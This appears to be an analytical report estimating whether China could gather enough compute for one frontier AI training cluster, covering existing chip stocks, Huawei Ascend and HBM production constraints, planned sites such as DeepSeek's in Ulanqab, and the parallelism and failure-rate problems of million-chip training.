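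ChinaTalk modelled how much the rule would delay China as a whole in reaching a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. By the end of 2028, each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops would add slightly more than a month to the delay, so stopping half of it would add five or six months. Chinese models might fall behind by less than that, because labs can still learn from other companies' models.

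The rule would also make it harder to pool compute inside China. If it stopped half of the rented compute in the middle case, developers would want another 500,000 H100e of good chips in China while a planner was trying to collect them.

### Chips suited to a large run

Many of the chips inside China would add little to a large training run. In ChinaTalk's April count, H20s, A100s, A800s, Ascend 910Bs, the few AMD chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers totaled about 750,000 H100e. The remaining 1.07 million or so, 59% of the compute inside the country, consisted of 499,000 in Ascend 910Cs, 452,000 in smuggled chips and 116,000 in H800s.

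ChinaTalk's November model gives a similar share by a different method. If the 1.2 million H100e outside China is a third of the compute suited to training the most advanced models, the other 2.4 million must be inside China. That is half of the 4.8 million H100e there in the high case, so the middle and high cases both use 50%. The category is broad enough to include clusters of little more than 2,000 chips, so a planner would still have to combine many of them.

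The low case also leaves out smuggled chips, which reduces the share to 34%. Nvidia would not repair them in a large cluster, although other engineers may be able to. Many also reached their users in small lots. One dealer in Epoch AI's evidence said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the largest order another described was for 2,000. Ownership can also be convoluted. Grunewald reports that, according to Chinese financing filings that Moonshot disputes, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Leaving out every smuggled chip is probably too strict, because the biggest alleged schemes involved tens of thousands of chips and some of those may have stayed together.

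These shares depend on which chips are counted. A planner desperate for compute could include H20s and 910Bs, but would need many more machines for the same amount of computation and would find it harder to make the different chips work together.

### Chips that serve users, and chips that seem idle

Corvino's demand-side study for ChinaTalk, which has only 20% of the national fleet at work, would leave more than 2.2 million H100e idle. But this apparent reserve is a product of the method:

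national fleet = (431,000 for inference + 128,000 for training) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

Corvino estimated the numerator, the amount of work, from separate evidence. The 20% in the denominator came from conversations and from ranges that other people had proposed. Changing that 20% by one percentage point in either direction changes the national total by about 140,000 H100e, which is more than the whole estimate for training.

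Chips doing work that Corvino missed would also look idle when the estimated use is compared with a count of chips. Corvino was least sure of the estimate for surveillance, military and industrial systems, which was 45,000 H100e. China has 600 to 700 million cameras, and tracking people across them could need far more compute than that.

The training estimate implies a smaller reserve. Corvino added up the likely training of five large companies, ten mid-sized labs and five state or military organisations, plus work on video, images and self-driving cars, and got 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino assumed that each chip spends four months of the year training at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours, which implies a total of about 128,000 H100e. These chips sit idle or serve users for the other eight months, so a planner could borrow them between training runs without stopping much else. Together,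 though, they have less than a tenth of the compute of Colossus 2.

Prices suggest that few good chips are idle. A rack of Nvidia's B300s that costs about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China this autumn, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese companies have also bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards this year because they can't get enough AI chips. An owner with unused Blackwells could sell or rent them for far more than they cost, so most owners who have kept them probably have a use for them. These prices are weak evidence about older chips, which could be idle in large numbers because few people want them.

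*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) calls the idea that China's data centres are empty a lazy assumption. It tracks more than 1,000 facilities, run by over 60 operators, with more than 24 gigawatts of capacity. Its data cannot show how many AI chips are idle, because the facilities do all kinds of computing and even a full building may contain AI chips that work only part of the day.

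The idle chips would also be hard to collect. China had 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each in September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). If each had 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, all 52 together would hold about 400,000 H100e, just over a quarter of Colossus 2's compute. Some, such as Horinger, are much larger, but a planner would still have to take the chips from dozens of centres to fill one giant cluster. Most idle compute looks like a poor reserve for a giant training run, because the good chips are mostly in use and many of the others are old, in transit or in small groups.

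A large cluster would have to take chips from existing work. Moving that work to older chips would limit the disruption. In April this was possible in theory, because inference needed 431,000 H100e and China had about 750,000 H100e in chips poorly suited to training. But demand is growing fast. If inference doubled during 2026, it would need about 860,000 H100e. If it grew fivefold, in line with the recent growth in AI use worldwide, it would need 2.2 million, more than all the compute that ChinaTalk counted inside China in April.

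The middle case assumes that owners could spare half of their suitable chips, the same share left for training in Blablová and Rahman's figures. The high case assumes 75%, which would require older chips to take over most inference. The low case assumes 25%, but even that could become too high. 24 Chasa reports that a Chinese official expects inference to take 85% of the country's AI compute by 2030.

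### What would be left

The table puts the steps together. Amounts are in millions of H100e.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total in 2026 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Chips abroad | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Chips inside China | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Share suited to a large run (assumed) | 34% | 50% | 50% |
| Suitable chips | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Share that owners could spare (assumed) | 25% | 50% | 75% |
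| Compute for one run | 0.15 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Compared with Colossus 2 | 10% | 61% | 122% |

In the middle case, China could gather about 900,000 H100e, about 11 times Horinger's 81,000 and enough for one of the largest clusters in the world. That cluster would be much smaller than Colossus 2, and the gap would widen in early 2027 if SpaceX completes its next expansion. The low case is slightly larger than Corvino's estimate of the chips China already uses for training. The extremes are unlikely, because each needs several guesses to be wrong in the same direction.

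All three results are also well below the AI Futures Project's assumption that China could put two-thirds of its compute into one project. The middle case uses about 20% of the national total and the high case 30%. The difference is smaller than it looks because only the main training run needs good chips in one place, and a project could use rented or older chips for experiments and inference.

The estimate depends most on the share of chips that owners could spare. Raising that share from 25% to 75%, with everything else at its middle value, increases the estimate from 450,000 to 1.35 million H100e. Using the low or high national total instead of the middle one gives 450,000 or 1.2 million, and leaving out the smuggled chips gives about 600,000. To match Colossus 2 with the chips it has now, China would have to divert 82% of its suitable chips from their present work in the middle case,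 or 61% in the high case. In the low case, even diverting all of them would supply less than half of the compute needed.

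## Whether new Chinese chips could fill one cluster

If Beijing filled one site with new chips instead of taking chips from existing services, the size of the cluster would depend on how many good chips China makes. Most would come from Huawei, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute in Chinese-made chips. In a study of Huawei's roadmap to 2031, Epoch AI estimates that the company will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's total is equivalent to 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's to 23 million. Measured this way, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range.

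### From wafer to finished chip

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. It prints many of them at once on a round wafer 30 cm across. SMIC cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, so it exposes each fine layer several times with older equipment. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, found that this method lets SMIC's newest 7-nanometre process, N+3, match the transistor density of TSMC's N6. That is about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

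Yield is the share of output that works. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI uses a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip to illustrate how yield falls as die size increases. If 70% of those dies worked, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would. Huawei reduced its logic dies from about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C to about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950, which on the same assumption would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer. Although a 950 has only two-thirds of the 910C's arithmetic speed, Huawei would get more than twice as much computing power from each wafer.

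High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from a different factory. Its makers thin ordinary memory dies (DRAM), stack eight or more of them and connect the layers with vertical wires. A packaging company then mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on a silicon base with thousands of fine connections. A failure at this last step can waste good dies and good memory. Epoch AI assumes that the step succeeds for 80% of 910Cs. In its model, it takes about five months to get from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Ascend.

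### Memory is the first limit

Huawei has relied heavily on foreign memory. Chinese buyers obtained about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement. The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of it in 2026.

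The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output by memory source. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by their speed. Its total is slightly lower than Epoch AI's because of rounding.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
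| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM supports only about a seventh of this compute. More than two-fifths is in 950PRs, which Huawei designed for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's request. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. The 950PR has less than half the bandwidth of a 950DT, so a planner would not choose it for a large training run. It is also unclear whether the 950PR uses HBM. Epoch AI thinks it doesn't, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) says a Huawei card with a 950PR carries 112 gigabytes of HBM. If Tom's Hardware is right, Huawei has a larger supply of HBM than Epoch AI thinks.

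In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026, because there would be enough Chinese HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000. Their estimate for Chinese HBM was close, but Huawei made more Ascends than they forecast by making 950PRs, smuggling memory and drawing on the remaining stockpile.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, would have to supply most of the replacement. In October 2026 two people familiar with its plans told Reuters that it would start making HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, although only 20% to 30% of its output worked, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix, the market leader. The Reuters report, published in The Standard as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, also said that the chips performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, in tests. At those yields, CXMT would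 need roughly three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of working chips. CXMT is going ahead because its customers have few alternatives, and memory from unofficial channels can cost several times more.

CXMT also has a financial reason to hold back on HBM. It makes nearly all its money from ordinary DRAM, which is scarce and currently more profitable. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026. They put its HBM capacity at 5,000 of 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. They expect government pressure to help raise HBM capacity to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028, when it would be a fifth of CXMT's total. Epoch AI's model uses these figures and assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028,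 as other Chinese chip designers take more.

A more hopeful report from South Korea's ET News, relayed by Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, says that CXMT is already converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM, a share that Wang and colleagues don't expect until 2028. The latest evidence is less encouraging. In late November, Tom's Hardware found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT's share prospectus lists no HBM project, and no production has been confirmed at XMC, a smaller company that Epoch AI counts as a second supplier. CXMT's new HBM packaging plant in Shanghai is due by the end of the year, so 2027 will test these forecasts better than 2026.

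### Whether SMIC can make enough logic dies

SMIC does not publish its yields, and the available descriptions are vague. Patel and colleagues call its 7-nanometre yields poor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) says SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC does on equivalent processes.

Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis were nevertheless optimistic about how many chips China could make. Their conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei was also building its own factories. They calculated that Huawei could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if HBM were available for every logic die China could make. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, over four times what Epoch AI now expects.

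TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a much lower starting point from Nikkei's sources, who estimated that China made fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month in early 2026 and wanted to reach 100,000 within one or two years. Even 20,000 could be enough for Huawei's present output. If SMIC used all of them for Ascend 950 dies and 35% of the dies worked, the wafers would yield enough dies for about 6 million chips a year. The supply of logic dies alone would limit Huawei to 1.5 million chips a year only if the yield fell to about 9%. But phone chips and other companies' AI chips also use some of the wafers, so the actual margin is smaller.

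The SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimates both point to memory as the main constraint, and Chinese negotiators asked Washington in 2025 to relax its HBM controls without asking for more access to TSMC or lithography machines. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company did not have enough capacity to meet demand even in China, but he did not name the scarce part. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* attributed the shortage to SMIC's difficulty in expanding 7-nanometre production. Which part is scarce matters to a planner because China could correct a shortage of HBM partly by ordering CXMT to make less ordinary DRAM, although CXMT would still need to convert its production lines and improve its yields.

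### Weaker chips become the limit from about 2028

Huawei plans to release a new generation of Ascend chips each year. At its annual conference in September 2026, it moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The table uses the specifications Tom's Hardware reported from the conference. The figures for the 980 are preliminary.

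| Chip | Due | H100e per chip | Memory | H100e per 1,000 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 144 GB | 3.5 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 1.0 | 288 GB | 3.5 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 1.8 | 288 GB | 6.3 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 3.6 | 384 GB | 9.5 |

Launching the 960DT earlier may add little to the total compute Huawei can produce. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT but also has twice the memory, so a given supply of HBM would yield half as many chips and the same total compute. Total compute could fall if Epoch AI is right in thinking that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have only 96 gigabytes each, because those chips provide 5.3 H100e per 1,000 gigabytes of HBM. A site would need half as many 960DTs as 950DTs for the same compute, which would simplify its network. Huawei did not explain how it would increase production.

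The 970 and 980 would use memory more efficiently, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Epoch AI separates the gap between the two companies into the amount of usable HBM each has and the compute it gets from each gigabyte. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, the figures would be:

2026: 73 times as much HBM × 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 200 times as much compute

2028: 11 times as much HBM × 9 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 100 times as much compute

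China's growing memory production would therefore close much of the first gap, but the second gap would more than triple. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. The 970, due in late 2028, would be the first Huawei chip to approach the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

SMIC's manufacturing processes will do little to improve Huawei's chips before 2030. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%, so Huawei must get most of its planned improvement from using larger dies and putting more of them in each package. Both make failures more costly. In the longer term, Huawei is relying on stacking one layer of logic on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip with stacked logic is due in 2030, and Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

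Stacking is much harder with large dies, because they are more likely to have defects and both layers have to work. Under Epoch AI's illustrative yields, about half of the two-layer stacks would work for a phone chip and about 1% for an 800 mm² AI chip, before counting faults from joining the layers. Huawei is practising on phone chips first. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, with denser layers than Huawei's.

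### DeepSeek's order

DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia is a test of how quickly a company can fill a large site with new Chinese chips. DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg story retold in Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* places the site in Ulanqab and puts its size at about one gigawatt. Part of the site could open in late 2027 or early 2028.

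Huawei is expected to make only a few hundred thousand 950DTs in 2026, according to Mint. Epoch AI estimates 320,000, which would make the order equal to half the year's production. Bloomberg's sources said delivery could take more than a year, because memory and other components are in short supply and Huawei has other customers to supply. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60%.

Even so, the chips would only match the compute of Huawei's Horinger campus today. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building, which is also for Ascend 950s, to provide about 270 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, DeepSeek's chips would use about 300 megawatts, less than a third of the gigawatt at DeepSeek's site if all of that power is for computing. DeepSeek can evidently arrange land and electricity faster than Huawei can make chips.

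The chips are meant for inference, although Huawei markets the 950DT for training. DeepSeek still trains on Nvidia hardware. So the largest known order for the chip shows that a Chinese company can concentrate a substantial share of new supply, but it would not directly add to a training cluster. Mint reports that China could have several clusters of similar size by the time the site opens, which suggests that Huawei will keep dividing its output among customers.

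A second project in Ulanqab is further along. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the data-centre operator Vnet's campus there already has 123,000 H100e, probably in Ascend 910Cs and possibly for ByteDance. That is 1.5 times Horinger's compute and about 8% of Colossus 2's. Vnet has said the campus handles requests related to training. Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 388,000 H100e and 700 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027.

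The projection is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own estimate of Huawei's production. The additional 265,000 H100e would take about 350,000 more 910Cs, or four-fifths of the number Huawei is expected to make in 2026. After that, Huawei should have no foreign memory left to make more of them. The same compute would take more than 500,000 950DTs. Vnet's tenant could have ordered early or bought from existing stocks, but the buildings may also be ready before the chips are.

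### How large one site could become

Suppose Beijing had reserved a fixed share of Huawei's output for one site from the start of 2026. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total output that year at 880,000 H100e. For 2028, it estimates about 1 million H100e from chips with Chinese HBM alone. It gives no total for 2027, but CXMT's planned wafer capacity and the five-month production delay suggest about 500,000 from chips with Chinese HBM. If Huawei also kept making 950PRs and chips with smuggled memory at their combined 2026 rate of 420,000 H100e a year, its output would be about 920,000 in 2027 and 1.42 million in 2028.

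The table shows how much compute the site would have at the end of each year, in millions of H100e. For the American record, it uses Colossus 2 in 2026 and Meta's Hyperion, which is due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028.

| End of | Huawei's output that year | Site with 25% | Site with 50% | Site with 90% | American record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 1.5 |
| 2027 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 3.7 |
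| 2028 | 1.42 | 0.81 | 1.61 | 2.90 | 3.7 or more |

With half of Huawei's output, the site would have 30% as much compute as the largest American site at the end of 2026 and 24% a year later. Its share could recover to 44% by the end of 2028, but only if no American site passed Hyperion before then. If the American record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 16 million H100e by the end of 2028, and the Chinese site would have a tenth of that. Even with 90% of Huawei's output, the site would not reach 2 million H100e until some time in 2028, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario had a Chinese site of that size in February 2027.

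These figures are generous to China in two ways. First, they count chips made in 2026, most of which Huawei has already sold, so a planner starting now would have to collect them from their owners. If the site received half of Huawei's output only from 2027 onwards, it would have about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2027 and 1.17 million at the end of 2028. Second, the figures include the 950PRs. Without them, a site that had received half of Huawei's other chips since the start of 2026 would have about 1 million H100e at the end of 2028.

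Adding chips from other Chinese designers would increase the part of the supply that depends on Chinese HBM by between a third and a half, because those designers get 25% to 35% of CXMT's HBM in Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's H200s could fill a site much faster, but Beijing has effectively blocked most imports of them. If the ET News report on CXMT is right, Huawei might produce about twice as much compute with Chinese HBM in 2027 as the table assumes. A site with half of Huawei's output would then have around 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2027, still only a third of Hyperion's planned total.

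Smuggled memory could make a larger difference. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, it could make about 11 million H100e that year. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion, even at a very low assumed price. But at that price, about $4 billion of smuggled memory would double what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone. The real cost would probably be several times higher, though a government that wanted one very large cluster might pay it. Getting that much memory past export controls would be harder than paying for it.

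China could have enough new chips to fill one very large cluster by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, the country's memory makers are starting 2 million DRAM wafers a month at the end of that year, 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, and half of that would fill a site with four to six times the present compute of Colossus 2. Some analysts put China's total capacity at the end of 2030 lower, at 1.4 million wafers a month. Epoch AI also had to guess the speed and memory of Huawei's 2030 chips.

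## Whether a million Chinese chips could train as one machine

A site full of chips can train one model only if the chips exchange results quickly enough and keep working for weeks. Both become harder as the number of chips grows, and China would need a lot of them. Colossus 2 has the compute of about 590,000 Nvidia B200s. Matching it would take 1.9 million Ascend 910Cs or nearly 3 million of the newer Ascend 950DTs. A million 950DTs would provide as much compute as about 500,000 H100s, a third of Colossus 2's total.

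### How engineers divide one run among chips

Engineers usually divide a large training run in several ways at once. The table shows the four main methods, ordered from most to least frequent data exchange between chips. It draws on *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (Liao 2026), a paper by the chief scientist of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip unit.

| Method | What the chips divide | What they exchange | How often |
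|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Each large multiplication | Partial results | Several times in every layer of the model |
| Expert parallelism | The model's "experts" | Pieces of text on their way to an expert and back | At every layer that has experts |
| Pipeline parallelism | Successive layers | Results that one group of layers passes to the next | Once per group of layers for each small portion of data |
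| Data parallelism | The training data | Corrections to the model's parameters | Once per step |

Many of the largest recent models contain hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text through only a few of them. This reduces computation but creates traffic between the chips that hold the experts.

Engineers can also use the table to decide where to put each chip. Chips that split a multiplication between them need the fastest links, so they go in the same server or rack, while chips that exchange only corrections can be in different halls.

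*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei used all four methods to train a 718-billion-parameter model. Huawei split multiplications over 8 chips, experts over 4 groups of those chips, and layers over 16 stages. One copy of the model therefore took 8 × 4 × 16 = 512 chips, and the cluster of about 6,000 chips had room for about 12 copies. The stages spent about 10% of the time waiting for work, down from 19% under a simpler schedule.

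Weaker chips increase the traffic. Liao points out that when a chip multiplies square blocks of numbers, doubling the length of a block's side requires eight times the arithmetic but only four times the data movement. If engineers cut the same job into smaller blocks for weaker chips, halving the side doubles the data moved for each calculation. Small memories also increase the traffic, because engineers must spread each copy of the model over more chips.

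The amount of data in each training step also limits cluster size. The Pangu cluster processed 1.46 million tokens (short fragments of text) a second and took 17.2 seconds per step, so each step covered about 25 million tokens, or roughly 4,100 per chip. With the same load per chip, a million chips would process about 4 billion tokens per step, and a run on 20 trillion tokens would update the model only about 5,000 times. Developers avoid such large steps because, beyond a certain size, adding data to a step barely improves the update. They could give each chip less data, though it would then do less work between exchanges, or they could train a much larger model and spread each copy over more chips.

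### What Huawei has shown, sold and announced

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting many of them tightly. Its UnifiedBus uses the same protocol within and between racks, and lets a chip read another chip's memory directly instead of sending a message and waiting for a reply. Liao puts the round trip at around a hundred nanoseconds, compared with tens of microseconds on an older network. All the chips in a system of more than 8,000 can reportedly synchronise in under ten microseconds.

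An early version of this network connects the 384 chips of the CloudMatrix 384. The network has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's NVLink, according to Blablová and Rahman, but it connects far more chips than the 72 in Nvidia's comparable racks. Huawei calls such a system a SuperPoD and a group of connected SuperPoDs a SuperCluster.

| System | Chips | H100e | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
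| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 290 | In use by many customers |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, display version | 1,024 | 500 | Shown |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, full size | 8,192 | 4,000 | On sale, but reports conflict on how widely customers use it |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | 256,000 | 128,000 | Huawei says it is deploying and testing one |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster, original plan | 524,288 | 265,000 | Announced in 2025 |
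| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | Over 1 million | About 1 million | Planned for 2027 |

Only the CloudMatrix 384 has a long record with customers. In September, Huawei said the Atlas 950 SuperPoD had entered large-scale commercial use (Global Times, 2026). But in a Q&A published by Huawei (2026), its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the training version was still in testing and large-scale supply would begin at the end of the year or early in 2027. Huawei may have been referring in September to systems with the 950PR, the inference chip it released earlier. The system in ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) was a demonstration with 1,024 chips, an eighth of the full design.

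The largest designs have also shrunk before being built. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) describes a cluster of 64 SuperPoDs, with 524,288 chips in total, covering about 64,000 square metres. A year later, Huawei was deploying a cluster with half as many chips. Even the smaller cluster would need 80% of the 320,000 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and DeepSeek has ordered another 160,000. The cluster is therefore probably far from complete, unless it contains many 950PR chips.

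A million-chip cluster is still only a plan. The Decoder's *Huawei doubles down on scale* (2025) reported that the Atlas 960 cluster would pass a million chips in 2027, while Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture designed to make 1 million AI chips work* says Huawei's design could "one day" do so. Liao's paper explains why the design should work but contains no measurements from a training run.

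Huawei expects its customers to need very large clusters because they plan very large models. Liao told journalists that six or seven Chinese labs would aim to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, and that 256,000 chips have roughly the memory such models require. Spreading each copy of a model over more chips would also limit how much the data per step grows.

### Training results on Ascend

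The Pangu run is the best documented large pre-training job on Ascend chips. The team began at 18.9% utilisation on about 4,000 chips and reached 30.0% on about 6,000. Most of the gain came from running communication and arithmetic at the same time, spreading work more evenly across the model's experts and using memory more carefully. The chips were apparently Ascend 910Bs, so the cluster amounted to only about 2,000 H100e.

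In June 2026, the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which appears to be the technical account of the same project, reports that utilisation rose from 11.67% with the public training recipe to 34.22%.

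The Shenzhen engineers' measurements show where the time went. In an early profile, communication took 52% of the chips' working time:

- 25% went on tensor and data parallelism
- 19% went on pipeline parallelism, much of it waiting for another stage
- 8% went on expert parallelism and less than 1% on everything else

Memory was part of the cause. Each chip had 64 gigabytes, so the engineers first had to split each multiplication over four chips. They later cut this to two by dividing the experts differently, and moved some data to the servers' ordinary memory. They also rewrote the code for operations that DeepSeek had designed with Nvidia's chips in mind. One of these operations kept the chip's vector arithmetic units busy less than 10% of the time. The work was post-training on a narrow subject, the mathematics of planning and logistics, so it is much better evidence that the chips can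 handle a model of that size than that they could handle a long pre-training run.

These percentages are not low by current standards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's B300s, or 18% with the slow periods after restarts included. But 21% of a B300's peak is about 470 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while 34% of a 910C's is about 260 trillion. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that Ascends' main disadvantage in clusters of this size is their lower peak speed rather than lower utilization.

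Software has been a more serious obstacle than the best results suggest. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascends, even with Huawei engineers on site, and had gone back to training on Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman wrote in 2025 that developers often found Huawei's programming tools unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei sent teams to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help convert their code. The Pangu and Shenzhen results show what expert teams can achieve after months of tuning. A pooled project could put such experts to work on one system, so that each lab would not have to solve the same problems separately.

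Training runs on thousands of chips can show how well individual chips calculate and whether one copy of a model runs efficiently. Going from 6,000 chips to a million mostly means adding copies or making each one larger. The work inside a copy may change little, but the copies must combine their updates to the model across a far bigger network, and no training step can finish until the slowest copy does. The efficiency measured on a small cluster is therefore closer to an upper limit for a million chips than to a forecast.

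Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, eight times as many chips as the Pangu run used. If its account is right, domestic chips can train a model at that scale, but a million chips would be 20 times as many.

### Failures every few minutes

Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 is a useful baseline, although it is now old. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs. That is one every 3.1 hours, or one for every 51,000 hours of work by a single chip:

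time between interruptions ≈ 51,000 hours ÷ number of chips

Huawei's new system should do better. ChinaTechNews reports that 1,000 chips run for an average of 300 hours between hardware failures, or 300,000 chip-hours per failure. This figure excludes software faults, and nobody has yet tested it in a very large cluster.

| Chips | At Llama 3's rate | At Huawei's stated hardware rate |
|---|---|---|
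| 8,192 | 6 hours | 37 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
| 256,000 | 12 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |

The network alone could produce many of these failures. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in less than half an hour, even if each link between a GPU and its switch lasted five years on average.

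In ordinary synchronous training, one failed chip stops the whole run. Developers protect themselves by saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the rest of the training state, at regular intervals. After a failure, they load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Ignoring the time needed to save checkpoints, the loss is roughly:

share of time lost ≈ (recovery time + half the time between checkpoints) ÷ time between failures

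If a cluster saved a checkpoint every 10 minutes and took 10 minutes to recover from each failure, 100,000 chips with a failure every 30 minutes would lose half their time. A million chips with a failure every three minutes would make almost no progress, because the next failure would usually come before the cluster had recovered from the last.

Recovery takes so long because the operator must find the fault, replace the machine, reconnect the chips and reload the data. Reconnection alone can take 1,000 seconds on 2,048 GPUs, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). Spare machines help if they are already running with the right software. With such spares, ByteDance recovered up to 10.87 times faster in tests on 16,384 GPUs, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). In three months, ByteDance's system identified 38,236 obvious failures and 5,948 hidden ones.

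A newer remedy is to take only the affected copy of the model offline after a failure, while the other copies keep training. The repaired copy then catches up and rejoins. Engineers from Meta and other organisations report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) that, at around 100,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after each failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

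It would not be enough for a million chips at Llama 3's failure rate, since a three-minute stall would take up all the time between failures. Losing copies of the model to failures could also matter. If each copy were offline for 10 minutes, about three would be missing at any moment. That would be negligible among 2,000 copies of a Pangu-sized model. But a 40-trillion-parameter model with the same number of parameters per chip would need about 28,000 chips per copy, so only 35 copies would fit, and losing three would idle nearly a tenth of the machine. The 950DT's larger memory would let each copy use fewer chips, which would reduce this loss.

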